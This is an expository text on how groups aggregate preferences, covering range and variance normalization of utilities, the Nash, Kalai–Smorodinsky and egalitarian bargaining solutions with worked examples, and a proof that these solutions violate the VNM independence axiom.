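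Karni and Weymark (2024) give a more direct argument in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They measure how strongly Alice prefers one option to another in terms of probability. If the change is as good for her as an extra 20% chance of her best outcome instead of her worst, her preference has strength 0.2. They then require the group to be indifferent between two options whenever two members disagree with equal strength and no one else has a preference. If Alice gains s and Bob loses s, the weighted sum changes by (w_A − w_B)·s, which is zero only if their weights are equal.

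Karni and Weymark accept that this way of comparing people is an ethical choice, since it treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. Marchant, in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, mentions another even-handed scale, which runs from 0 up to the number of distinct levels in a person's ranking. On that scale, someone who sorts the outcomes into ten levels would count for more than someone who only divides them into good and bad.

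### Variance normalization

Another approach equalizes how much each member's utility varies across outcomes. Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x, and let mᵢ be member i's expected utility under those probabilities. Then:

σᵢ² = Σ p(x)·(uᵢ(x) − mᵢ)²

vᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / σᵢ

The variance of member i's utility is σᵢ², so dividing by σᵢ gives every member's utility a variance of 1. The group then adds up the rescaled utilities vᵢ.

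MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that this rule comes closest to giving everyone an equal say. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and must compare how much is at stake under each, but the mathematics is the same for a group.

Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes. Alice likes one and is indifferent between the rest, while Bob likes five and dislikes five. Range normalization gives each of them a utility gap of 1 between their better and worse outcomes. But if the group chooses between two outcomes picked at random, Alice has a preference in only 20% of cases and Bob in 56%, so Bob has more influence over what the group does. Variance normalization compensates by making Alice's gap about 3.3 and Bob's 2.

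We can also make the argument geometrically by drawing each member's utilities as an arrow from the origin, which represents total indifference, with one coordinate for each outcome. If we weight the coordinates by probability, the arrow's length is σᵢ. Variance normalization makes all the arrows the same length before adding them, so each member pulls the group equally far from indifference.

This notion of equal say depends on how we measure distance. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the idea precise in two ways and find that reasonable assumptions can lead to variance normalization under both. Under one of them, range normalization can also result, so they recommend variance normalization only tentatively.

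The rule also requires the members to agree on probabilities. If Alice's favourite outcome had a 50% chance instead of 10%, her gap would shrink from 3.3 to 2. Members who disagree about that chance will disagree about her weight, and each has a reason to argue for a figure that favours them. Range normalization avoids this by ignoring probabilities, but then an outcome with almost no chance of happening can determine someone's scale. When the options themselves are uncertain, the group still has to reconcile its members' beliefs, which Brandl does by averaging them.

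### The current menu or everything possible

Someone also has to decide which outcomes count when finding a member's best and worst. Peitler and Schlag show that the answer depends on which of Arrow's restrictions the group relaxes. They require the group's preferences to satisfy the VNM axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity. Arrow's framework adds two restrictions on what may influence the ranking of the menu, meaning the outcomes that are currently feasible:

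- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** preferences about outcomes off the menu make no difference.
- **Menu independence:** removing an outcome from the menu does not change the ranking of those that remain.

No rule satisfies all five conditions. Peitler and Schlag weaken one restriction at a time so that it covers only comparable outcomes. An outcome is comparable to a set if each member finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the set. The lottery may differ from member to member, so an outcome can be comparable without being redundant. In Brandl's example, Z is comparable to X and Y even if it is worth 0.9 to both people and no single lottery over X and Y gives both of them 0.9.

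| | Rescaling over the menu | Rescaling over all possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction kept in full | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Menu independence |
| Restriction weakened | Menu independence | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Where Peitler and Schlag recommend it | Bargaining | Government policy |

In each case, the sum of range-normalized utilities is the only rule left if a group of n members has at least 2n + 4 possible outcomes. Dhillon and Mertens had already characterized the rule that rescales over all possible outcomes.

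The proof gets equal weights from polar outcomes, each of which is best for one member and worst for everyone else. For the menu-based rule, let e be Alice's polar outcome and f be Bob's.

1. Suppose the group likes e at least as much as f.
2. Exchange Alice's and Bob's preferences. By anonymity, the group still likes e at least as much as f, although e is now best for Bob and f is best for Alice.
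3. Replace e and f on the menu with copies, e′ and f′, that every member finds exactly as good as the originals. Swapping in comparable outcomes changes nothing, so the group likes e′ at least as much as f′.
4. Since e and f are now off the menu, members can change their minds about them without affecting the group's ranking. Let everyone come to find f exactly as good as e′, and e exactly as good as f′. Then put e and f back and remove the copies. The group now likes f at least as much as e.
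5. The members' preferences over e and f are the same as at the start, so the group must be indifferent between the two. In the weighted sum of rescaled utilities, e scores w_A and f scores w_B, so the weights are equal.
6. For an ordinary menu, add a polar outcome for each member that is only as good as that member's best existing outcome and only as bad as the others' worst. These additions don't extend anyone's range, so the group can add them, establish that the weights are equal, and remove them without changing how it ranks the original outcomes. If no such outcomes exist, independence of irrelevant alternatives gives the same result, because opinions about outcomes off the menu can't matter.

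The menu-based rule satisfies the VNM axioms within each menu but can be inconsistent between menus. When there are two options, every member with a preference gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so the rule becomes a majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks X above Y above Z, Bob ranks Y above Z above X, and Carol ranks Z above X above Y. The group then chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each by two votes to one. Someone could exploit this cycle to take money from the group. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show that every statistical method that rescales separately for each decision can produce such cycles, which is one reason they prefer to rescale across all the decisions someone might face.

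A majority vote also gives the wrong answer in the kindergarten case, where four children get an extra toy each if the fifth dies rather than recovers. Rescaling over only those two outcomes favours the fifth child's death by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag add possible outcomes in which one of the other children dies instead. A toy is then a tiny part of each of the other four children's ranges, while recovery is nearly all of the fifth child's, so the sum favours recovery.

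### Why the normalized sum can favour separate prices

In Peitler and Schlag's example, a monopolist sells to students and adults. They rescale each group's consumer surplus by dividing it by what it would be at the lowest possible price, which they set at the production cost of $0. That surplus is $40,000 for students and $245,000 for adults. Banning separate prices for the two groups raises total consumer surplus, but the sum of the rescaled surpluses can be higher with separate prices.

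| | Separate prices ($20 and $35) | Uniform price ($30) |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| A student's rescaled utility | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| An adult's rescaled utility | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Average, if there are equally many of each | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The two measures disagree because total surplus counts every dollar equally, while the normalized sum counts a dollar for students about six times as much as a dollar for adults when the groups are the same size. Students get more weight because they have less to gain overall, so their loss of $7,500 outweighs the adults' gain of $18,750. If fewer than about 29% of customers are students, the normalized sum favours the uniform price instead. The two measures would also agree if adults actually compensated the students.

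The calculation is the same whether students have a small potential surplus because they are poor or because they are rich and don't much care for the product, though it may seem fair only in the first case. The result also depends on which prices count as possible. If we excluded prices below $20, the threshold would fall from 29% to about 17%. If we considered only the two pricing policies being compared, the larger group would always get the one it prefers.

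### Adding an outcome that nobody would choose

Suppose Alice's utilities for X and Y are 1 and 0, and Bob's are 0 and 1, so the two outcomes tie. Now add Z, which is worth −1 to Alice and 0 to Bob. Nobody would choose Z, because X is better for Alice and just as good for Bob. But adding Z widens Alice's range, so her rescaled utilities for X, Y and Z become 1, 0.5 and 0. The total for X is still 1, but the total for Y rises to 1.5. Bob can therefore get Y chosen by insisting that the group list an outcome that is worse for Alice than either X or Y.

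Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) note in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called the 0–1 rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this kind of dependence. They propose measuring each member's range only over the Pareto frontier. Z is not on the frontier, so adding it would no longer affect the choice. This removes the easiest way to manipulate the list, but a new Pareto-optimal outcome can still change a member's range.

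### The incentive to exaggerate

Members may also misreport their preferences. In this example, Alice and Carol want X, Bob wants Y, and all three think fairly well of a compromise.

| | X | Compromise | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Carol | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |

If everyone reports honestly, the group chooses the compromise. If Alice instead reports that the compromise is worth only 0.4 to her, its total falls to 1.9 and she gets X. Bob can restore the compromise by reporting a utility of 1 for it, but Alice can then defeat it again by reporting 0.

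Suppose a member doesn't know what the others will report, and a higher score for an outcome increases its chance of being chosen in proportion to the chance it already has. The member's expected gain from reporting scores s(x) is then proportional to the covariance between those scores and the member's true utilities. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, the best report gives 1 to every outcome with utility above the member's expected utility and 0 to every outcome below it. Range normalization then becomes approval voting, in which people mark each option as acceptable or not.

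Under variance normalization, all reports have the same variance, and the covariance between a member's scores and their true utilities is highest when the scores are an increasing linear function of those utilities. Members therefore do best by reporting honestly, because exaggerating some scores reduces their influence over other outcomes. But this requires members to share the probabilities that the group uses. A member who thinks an outcome is twice as likely as the group does should report its utility as twice as far from their expected utility as it really is.

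Members who know one another's preferences can also gain by misreporting their own. With equal probabilities for the three outcomes in the table, variance normalization also favours the compromise over X, by 1.10 to 0.68. If Alice again lowers her reported utility for the compromise from 0.7 to 0.4, X wins by 0.94 to 0.62.

### Utility monsters and outnumbered members

A utility monster is an imaginary being that gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would give it everything. If utility only represents preferences, someone could seem to become a monster just by multiplying their utilities by a thousand. Both kinds of normalization undo the multiplication. Under range normalization, no member can contribute more than 1 to the difference in total utility between two outcomes, however strongly they say they feel.

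The same limit applies when one person really has more at stake. If the worst possible outcome is a headache for Alice and death for Bob, range normalization treats avoiding the headache and avoiding death as equally important. Adding worse outcomes for Alice would correct this, but someone must first recognize the difference between a headache and death to know which outcomes to add.

Rescaling doesn't protect a member from being outnumbered. Suppose Alice and Carol want X, Bob wants Y, and there are no other options. The total is 2 for X and 1 for Y, so Bob loses every time this choice comes up. Letting Bob have his way a third of the time would give an average total of 5/3, which is less than 2, so the group still prefers X every time.

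Marchant points out that a few people with strong preferences can outweigh many with slight ones. Suppose Bob disagrees with Alice and Carol on two issues. The first accounts for 0.9 of Bob's utility range and 0.1 of each of theirs, and the second accounts for 0.1 of his and 0.9 of each of theirs. If the group rescales over both issues together, Bob wins the first by 0.9 to 0.2 and loses the second by 1.8 to 0.1. If it rescales for each issue separately, he loses both by two to one.

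A compromise has to be very good to beat a majority's favourite. If it is worth the same amount c to Alice, Bob and Carol, its total is 3c, so it beats X only if c is more than 2/3. With nine members against one, c must be more than 0.9. A compromise worth 0.85 to everyone would lose, and the tenth member would get their worst outcome despite having the same weight as everyone else. That member might have done better by refusing to take part, but the formula does not include what members would get if someone refused.

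## Bargaining solutions that measure gains from a disagreement point

A bargaining solution picks an outcome from a feasible set and a disagreement point, so it takes account of what members would have if someone refused. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that theorists don't usually count maximizing the sum of utilities as a bargaining solution, because the sum can leave someone worse off than with no agreement. The best-known solution, which Nash proposed in 1950, multiplies the members' gains instead of adding up their utilities. It chooses the feasible outcome that maximizes

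(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

where dᵢ is member i's utility without an agreement. It considers only outcomes that leave nobody below dᵢ.

### Nash's four axioms

Nash considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's tastes. Instead of modelling their offers and counteroffers, he asked what conditions a reasonable agreement should meet:

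- **Pareto optimality:** the agreement lies on the Pareto frontier.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't change which outcome they agree on.
- **Symmetry:** if exchanging the two people's gains leaves the set of feasible gains unchanged, both gain the same amount.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if they would agree on some outcome when many are available, they still agree on it after losing some of the others.

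The last condition concerns removing some of the available outcomes. It differs from Arrow's condition of the same name, which concerns opinions about unavailable outcomes, and from the VNM independence axiom. Nash argues that if two people regard a certain bargain as fair, they should be willing to promise not to consider some of the others, and this promise turns the larger problem into the smaller one.

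### Why the axioms lead to the product

The proof for two people takes five steps. All of them measure utilities from the disagreement point, so that d = (0, 0).

1. **Find the largest product.** Let p be the feasible point with the largest product of gains. There is only one, because if two points tied, the point halfway between them would have a larger product.

2. **Rescale.** Divide each person's utilities by that person's gain at p, so that p becomes (1, 1). By scale invariance, this doesn't affect the agreement.

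3. **Draw a line through p.** On the new scales, no feasible point has gains that add up to more than 2. Suppose there were one, at (1 + x, 1 + y) with x + y above zero. Since the feasible set is convex, the group could also move a small fraction t of the way there from p. The product would be (1 + tx)(1 + ty) = 1 + t(x + y) + t²xy. When t is small enough, the last term is negligible and the product is greater than 1. But p already has the largest product, which is 1.

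4. **Enlarge the feasible set.** Add outcomes until the set is a large square with one side on the line where the gains add up to 2, placed so that exchanging the two people leaves it unchanged. By symmetry they must gain equally, and by Pareto optimality they must be on that line, so they agree on (1, 1).

5. **Remove the extra outcomes.** The point (1, 1) was feasible before the enlargement, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is also the agreement in the original problem.

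Maximizing the product does satisfy all four axioms. For example, doubling Bob's utilities doubles every product, so the same outcome still has the largest one. With n members the proof is much the same, except that the gains on the new scales add up to at most n. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff interprets the argument as a way to extend the answer for a straight frontier, where an even split seems natural, to a curved one.

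A strategic argument also supports the same outcome. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* reports that two self-interested people who take turns making offers will approach the Nash solution as they become more patient.

### What the product guarantees each member

If some feasible outcome makes everyone better off than disagreement, the product of the members' gains from it is positive. An outcome that leaves even one member at the disagreement point has a product of zero, so the group will never choose it. The rule has to exclude outcomes that leave anyone worse off than disagreement separately, because two losses also multiply to a positive number.

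In the earlier case where Alice and Bob each get 30 without an agreement, an equal-weight sum chose (90, 20) over (40, 40) and left Bob below the disagreement point. The product of gains is largest for a lottery with a 15% chance of (90, 20) and an 85% chance of (40, 40), which gives Alice an expected utility of 47.5 and Bob 37. Bob still has a 15% chance of ending up with 20, because the guarantee covers only expected utility before the draw.

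Maximizing the product of gains also guarantees each of two people at least half of the largest gain they could have had. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, attributes this property to Joel Sobel. It follows from step 3. When utilities are scaled so that both people gain 1 at the solution, the gains in any possible outcome add up to at most 2, so neither person could have gained more than 2 without the other falling below zero. With n members, the guarantee falls to 1/n of the largest gain.

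The rule can't choose between agreements when one member can't gain from any of them, because the product of the members' gains is then zero for every agreement, however much the others could gain. The group has to decide separately what to do about that member.

### The weights that the product implies

The product responds to percentage changes. If Alice's gain rises by 1% and Bob's falls by 1%, the product stays almost the same. More exactly, a small change in the members' utilities changes the logarithm of the product by the sum of Δuᵢ/(uᵢ − dᵢ). At the Nash outcome, no small feasible change can make this sum positive. Because the feasible set is convex, no large one can either. The Nash outcome therefore also maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, in which member i has the weight

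wᵢ = 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ)

with uᵢ taken at the Nash outcome itself. On any given scale, the less a member has gained, the more that member counts at the margin.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money but can swap possessions, and each values a collection of objects at the sum of the objects' separate values. At the Nash outcome, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, and Jack gives Bill the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so their weights are 1/12 and 1/5.

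| Object | Owner before | Value to Bill | Value to Jack | Bill's value ÷ 12 | Jack's value ÷ 5 | Owner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.80 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.20 | Bill |
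| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |

Each object goes to the person whose weighted value for it is higher. Maximizing the unweighted sum would leave the ball with Bill, but giving it to Jack lowers Bill's gain from 14 to 12 and raises Jack's from 4 to 5, so the product of their gains rises from 56 to 60.

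Because the two scales are arbitrary, we can't conclude from these numbers that Bill gained more from the trade than Jack. We also can't start from the weights, because we find them only by solving the problem. They usually differ from one problem to the next, and this variation is why the rule conflicts with the VNM independence axiom.

### Dividing 100 units, and two against one

When Alice and Bob divide 100 units and get nothing without an agreement, the product of their gains is x(100 − x), where x is Alice's share. This equals 2,500 − (x − 50)², so it is largest when each gets 50. A weighted sum of their gains is never higher at the equal split than at both extremes, where one person gets everything.

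Suppose again that Alice values each unit at $1 and Bob at $3. Without side payments, each still gets 50 units. With side payments, Bob should take all 100 units and pay Alice $150, so that each gains $150. Nash observed that bargainers who can exchange money always end up with equal money profits, so his solution determines how to divide the surplus, which the weighted sum does not.

Now let Alice and Carol want X and Bob want Y. Each person's utility is 1 for the outcome they want and 0 for the other, and they all get 0 if they can't agree. If X happens with probability p, Alice and Carol each expect p and Bob expects 1 − p, so the product of their gains is p²(1 − p).

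| Chance of X | Alice and Carol each expect | Bob expects | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 1.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.148 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.081 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The product is largest when p, the probability of X, is 2/3, while the unweighted sum is largest when X is certain. The implied weights are 1.5 each for Alice and Carol and 3 for Bob, so X and Y tie at 3 in the weighted sum. A group that maximized the weighted sum would therefore be indifferent between X, Y and every lottery over them, whereas a group that maximizes the product strictly prefers the lottery with p = 2/3. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) rejects the Nash solution because this preference violates the VNM axioms.

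The product also helps the outnumbered member when a compromise is available. Under range normalization, a compromise worth 0.85 to each of ten members lost to the favourite of nine. If everyone gets 0 without an agreement, maximizing the product gives a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the compromise and a 1/3 chance of the majority's favourite. The nine then expect 0.9 each, and the tenth expects about 0.57.

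The number of agents on each side still matters under this rule. If only Alice and Bob were bargaining, X would have a probability of 1/2, and adding Carol raises it to 2/3. That seems fair if Carol is another person with a stake in the decision, but it also gives Alice a reason to send two representatives instead of one.

### Unequal bargaining weights

Some groups have a reason to count members unequally, perhaps because one partner owns more of the firm. They can drop the symmetry axiom and give each member a positive exponent, with exponents that add up to 1:

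(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) calls the rule that maximizes a weighted geometric mean of the gains the weighted Nash solution, and treats the original Nash solution as the special case with equal weights. Member i's weight at the margin becomes wᵢ/(uᵢ − dᵢ), where wᵢ is the member's weight in the mean and uᵢ − dᵢ is the member's gain.

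When Alice and Bob divide 100 units, Alice gets 100 times her exponent. With exponents of 0.501 and 0.499, the shares are 50.1 and 49.9 units, whereas the same weights in a weighted sum gave Alice everything. As long as every exponent is positive, small changes in the exponents lead to small changes in what the members get. This is because the logarithm of the product curves downward, so it has a single peak on a convex feasible set, and the peak moves gradually as the exponents change.

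The exponents can also represent headcount. If Alice and Carol want exactly the same thing, we can treat them as one bargainer with an exponent of 2/3 and give Bob 1/3, and the probability of X is again 2/3. The weighted rule doesn't specify how a group should choose the exponents, but small differences in them lead to only small differences in the outcome.

### Equal shares of the best case, and equal gains

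Two other solutions equalize something instead of maximizing a product. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, give all members the same fraction of the largest gain they could hope for. Let bᵢ be member i's best utility among the feasible outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the highest feasible point at which

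(uᵢ − dᵢ)/(bᵢ − dᵢ) is the same for every member.

The egalitarian solution, which goes back to Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, is the highest feasible point at which

uᵢ − dᵢ is the same for every member.

To see how the solutions differ, suppose Alice and Bob divide 100 units and get nothing if they don't agree. Alice's utility is the number of units she receives. Bob's is the square root of the number he receives, so he has diminishing returns.

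| Rule | Alice's units | Bob's units | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 99.75 | 0.25 | 99.75 | 0.5 |
| Sum after range normalization | 75 | 25 | 75 | 5 |
| Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 5.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 38.2 | 61.8 | 6.2 |
| Egalitarian | 9.5 | 90.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The Nash solution maximizes x√(100 − x), which gives Alice two thirds of the total. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice and Bob the same fraction of their best case. Alice could get at most 100 and Bob at most 10, so x/100 must equal √(100 − x)/10, and each gets 61.8% of their maximum. The egalitarian solution requires equal gains, so x = √(100 − x).

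The egalitarian division looks absurd only because Bob's numbers are small. If we multiplied his utilities by ten, the egalitarian solution would give Alice 61.8 units and the plain sum would give her 75, while the three rules in the middle of the table would give the same divisions as before. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a basic split in bargaining theory. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions need utilities that mean something concrete, such as willingness to pay, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions work with VNM utilities.

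The egalitarian solution is not scale invariant, but new opportunities never make anyone worse off under it, because they can't lower the highest gain that everyone can have equally. The solution can also violate Pareto optimality. If Bob can't gain more than 20 from any agreement, Alice gains only 20 as well, even if she could gain 60 without reducing his gain.

Kalai–Smorodinsky has a similar problem when there are more than two members. Suppose Alice wants X, Bob wants Y, and Carol is equally happy with either. A fair coin toss would give them 1/2, 1/2 and 1 of their largest possible gains, but the rule requires equal fractions, so Carol would be held down to 1/2. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai 1983) modifies the rule by rescaling the members' utilities and comparing outcomes lexicographically. The group first makes the lowest fraction as high as possible,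 then the next lowest, and so on, which allows Carol her full 1.

Neither rule gives much weight to how many members are on each side. With Alice and Carol on one side and Bob on the other, both rules give X a probability of 1/2. They would do the same with nine members against one, where the Nash solution would give X a probability of 0.9.

### When new options make someone worse off

Kalai and Smorodinsky keep three of Nash's axioms and replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity condition. Suppose the feasible set grows so that Alice's best case stays the same and, for any utility Alice might get, Bob can now get at least as much as before. The condition requires that the solution not give Bob less than it did before.

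The Nash solution can make an agent worse off when his opportunities improve. Suppose the options are (100, 0), (75, 75), (0, 100) and lotteries over them, where the second number is Bob's utility and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The Nash outcome is (75, 75). If (100, 70) is added, it becomes the Nash outcome because its product of gains is 7,000, compared with 5,625 for (75, 75), and Bob's utility falls from 75 to 70. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each agent's utility rises from 75 to 76.9.

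But under Kalai–Smorodinsky, Alice can lose just because Bob's best case has improved. Suppose there are 100 units and neither Alice nor Bob can use more than 50. Both get 50. Then Bob finds a use for the other 50, which doubles his best case to 100. Equal fractions of their best cases now give Alice 33.3 units and Bob 66.7. Alice's use for the units hasn't changed, and the old division is still feasible and Pareto optimal. She loses a third of her share because Bob could now use all 100 units, an outcome she would never have accepted and the group doesn't choose. The Nash and egalitarian solutions both leave her with 50.

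This objection seems more serious than the one against Nash, at least for a group that wants to protect its members, because it resembles the earlier trick of listing an irrelevant outcome to change a member's range. Bob could invent a use for 100 units to get a larger share. The best reply is that Bob now gives up something real when he accepts 50 units, while Alice gives up nothing.

Nalebuff develops this idea of counting what people give up. When Nalebuff's small company negotiated with a partner 2,000 times its size over how to divide $5 million in savings, the partner asked for 80%. It argued that this would make the two sides' gains equal, because it would take $4 million to please a large firm as much as $1 million would please a small one. Nalebuff's side replied that the small firm should get the larger share if sacrifices were equalised instead, because if money mattered so little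 to the partner, it could easily give up $4 million.

The Nash axioms don't fully resolve this ambiguity. Nalebuff imagines two people sharing a serving of broccoli, one of whom wants all of it and the other only two thirds. The axioms give each person half the serving when applied to gains. When applied to sacrifices, measured from each person's ideal outcome, they give one third to the less hungry person and two thirds to the other. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the less hungry person 40% and the other 60% whichever way we measure, because people who get the same fraction of their ideal outcome also miss out on the same fraction of it. Nalebuff acknowledges that there is still a reason to start with gains, because the parties can always end up at the disagreement point but usually can't all have their ideal outcome.

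### Scales on which adding and equalizing agree

Adding gains and equalizing them both require a common unit, which preferences don't supply. But the group can choose the units so that the same outcome maximizes the total gain and equalizes the gains, and that outcome is the Nash solution. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) proposed more generally that an outcome is acceptable only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both equitable and efficient (having the largest total).

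Dividing each of the n members' gains by what that member gains at the Nash outcome makes everyone's gain there equal to 1. By the argument in step 3 above, no feasible outcome has gains that add up to more than n on these scales, so the Nash outcome has the largest total. Its gains are also equal, and no feasible outcome gives everyone more than 1, because the total would then exceed n.

For the other half, suppose that on some scales an outcome gives everyone a gain of 1 and also has the largest total, n. The average gain in every other feasible outcome is at most 1. For outcomes in which nobody loses, the product of the gains is at most the average raised to the nth power, so it is also at most 1. The original outcome has a product of exactly 1, so it is the Nash outcome. If we required only that the smallest gain be as large as possible, and not that the gains be equal, other outcomes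 could also qualify when there are three or more members.

In the square-root example, the required scale multiplies Bob's utilities by about 11.5. Both people then gain 66.7, and no other division has a larger total. This agreement between equal gains and the largest total is a good reason to use the product when a group has no independent way to compare its members, but a weaker one when it does. If Alice is starving and Bob is not, they may know that a unit matters more to her, and scales chosen to make the two principles agree would not reflect that knowledge.

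When two people's utilities have a common unit, the Nash outcome lies on the frontier between the outcome that maximizes the sum of their gains and the outcome that equalizes them. Rachmilevitch argued in 2014 that it leans towards the sum. Whenever the Nash solution gives both people the same gain, it also maximizes the sum, but it can maximize the sum without giving them the same gain. In the example with the added option (100, 70), that option is both the Nash outcome and the one with the largest sum, while the egalitarian solution gives each person 76.9. Rachmilevitch also considered a rule that maximizes the average of the total gain and the smaller of the two gains. If each person's best gain is 1, the Nash outcome always lies between the outcome of this rule and the outcome that maximizes the sum.

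How much this shows depends on the measure used. In the square-root example, after rescaling, Alice gets 61.8 units under both the averaging rule and full equality, and 75 under the sum. The Nash solution gives her 66.7, which is between the two amounts, as the theorem says, but closer to the equal outcome.

In 2023 Rachmilevitch qualified the earlier finding with a criterion based on the ratio of a person's marginal utility to their utility at the Nash division, which is the same for both people. The solution counts as closer to utilitarianism if this ratio is below 1 and closer to egalitarianism if it is above 1. In the square-root example, the ratio is 1.5 when the whole pie is one unit but 0.015 when the same pie is 100 units, which reverses the classification. Calling the Nash solution a compromise between the two principles is therefore safer than saying which one it favours.

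With three people, the Nash solution isn't always a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions. Suppose a whole pie is worth 10 to Alice, 5 to Bob and 1 to Carol. Maximizing the sum of utilities gives Alice the whole pie, and the egalitarian solution gives each person a utility of 0.77. The Nash solution gives each person a third of the pie, so Bob gets a utility of 1.67, more than under either of the other rules.

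### Which compromise people choose

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer the outcome with the largest sum or the largest product. They asked participants to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equal-sized groups. The proposals would cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or add years of life. Participants chose the "best compromise".

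In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the larger sum and the third has the larger product. The main experiment used 18 numerical scenarios in which the two rules disagreed, each presented in all four health contexts. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw bar charts whose total area corresponded to the sum, three-dimensional boxes whose volume corresponded to the product, or both. Each condition had 102 participants and yielded 216 responses to those 18 scenarios.

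| What participants saw | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% |
| Area charts | 76% | 12% |
| Volume charts | 67% | 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |

Random guessing would give 33% for each. Participants favoured the product even when the charts displayed the sum, so the charts did not just lead people to the answer they illustrated. Moore and colleagues also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Wherever the two rules gave different answers, participants preferred the product's, however large the penalty. The researchers also tested GPT-4, a language model, which favoured the product even more strongly than the human participants did.

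The result for participants who saw only numbers is less secure. When the same proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product, only 42% of participants who saw no charts chose it, compared with 64% to 76% of those who saw charts. Many people apparently found the numbers hard to compare without charts. All the participants were adults in the United States. Asking them for the best compromise may also have encouraged them to look for an even distribution, and asking which proposal would do the most good, for example, might have produced different answers.

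The experiment also can't separate a preference for the product from a belief in diminishing returns. As Moore and colleagues note, maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms. Someone who thinks the first $50 off a medical bill matters more than the next $50 could choose the third proposal by adding up benefits. Even if the benefit is only the square root of the amount saved, the third proposal scores 21.4 and the second scores 21.1. Because the scenarios didn't specify what would happen if the groups failed to agree, the answers also provide little evidence about whether people think a fair compromise should depend on the disagreement point.

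## Why bargaining solutions break the independence axiom

When Alice and Bob both want an indivisible prize, the Nash solution gives each a 50% chance of getting it. The group then ranks a coin toss above both of its possible results, which no agent that satisfies the VNM axioms can do.

### The proof

Peitler and Schlag prove that neither the Nash solution nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can come from a group preference that satisfies the axioms. Suppose Alice and Bob are bargaining over a prize. Each has utility 1 with the prize and 0 without it, and both get 0 if they don't agree. Let a be the outcome in which Alice gets the prize, b the outcome in which Bob gets it, and t a fair toss between the two. Exchanging Alice and Bob leaves the problem unchanged, so any symmetric and Pareto optimal rule must select (1/2, 1/2). If the rule expresses what the group prefers, the group strictly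 prefers t to both a and b.

1. Think of a as a toss that gives Alice the prize on heads and also on tails. Then t and a are the same on heads and differ only on tails, when t gives the prize to Bob.
2. By independence, the shared half can't affect the ranking. Since the group prefers t to a, it must prefer b to a.
3. In the same way, t and b differ only on heads. Since the group prefers t to b, it must prefer a to b.
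4. The group can't prefer each outcome to the other, so its preferences violate independence.

The proof holds even if the group can't actually toss a coin, as long as it could rank the toss if one were possible.

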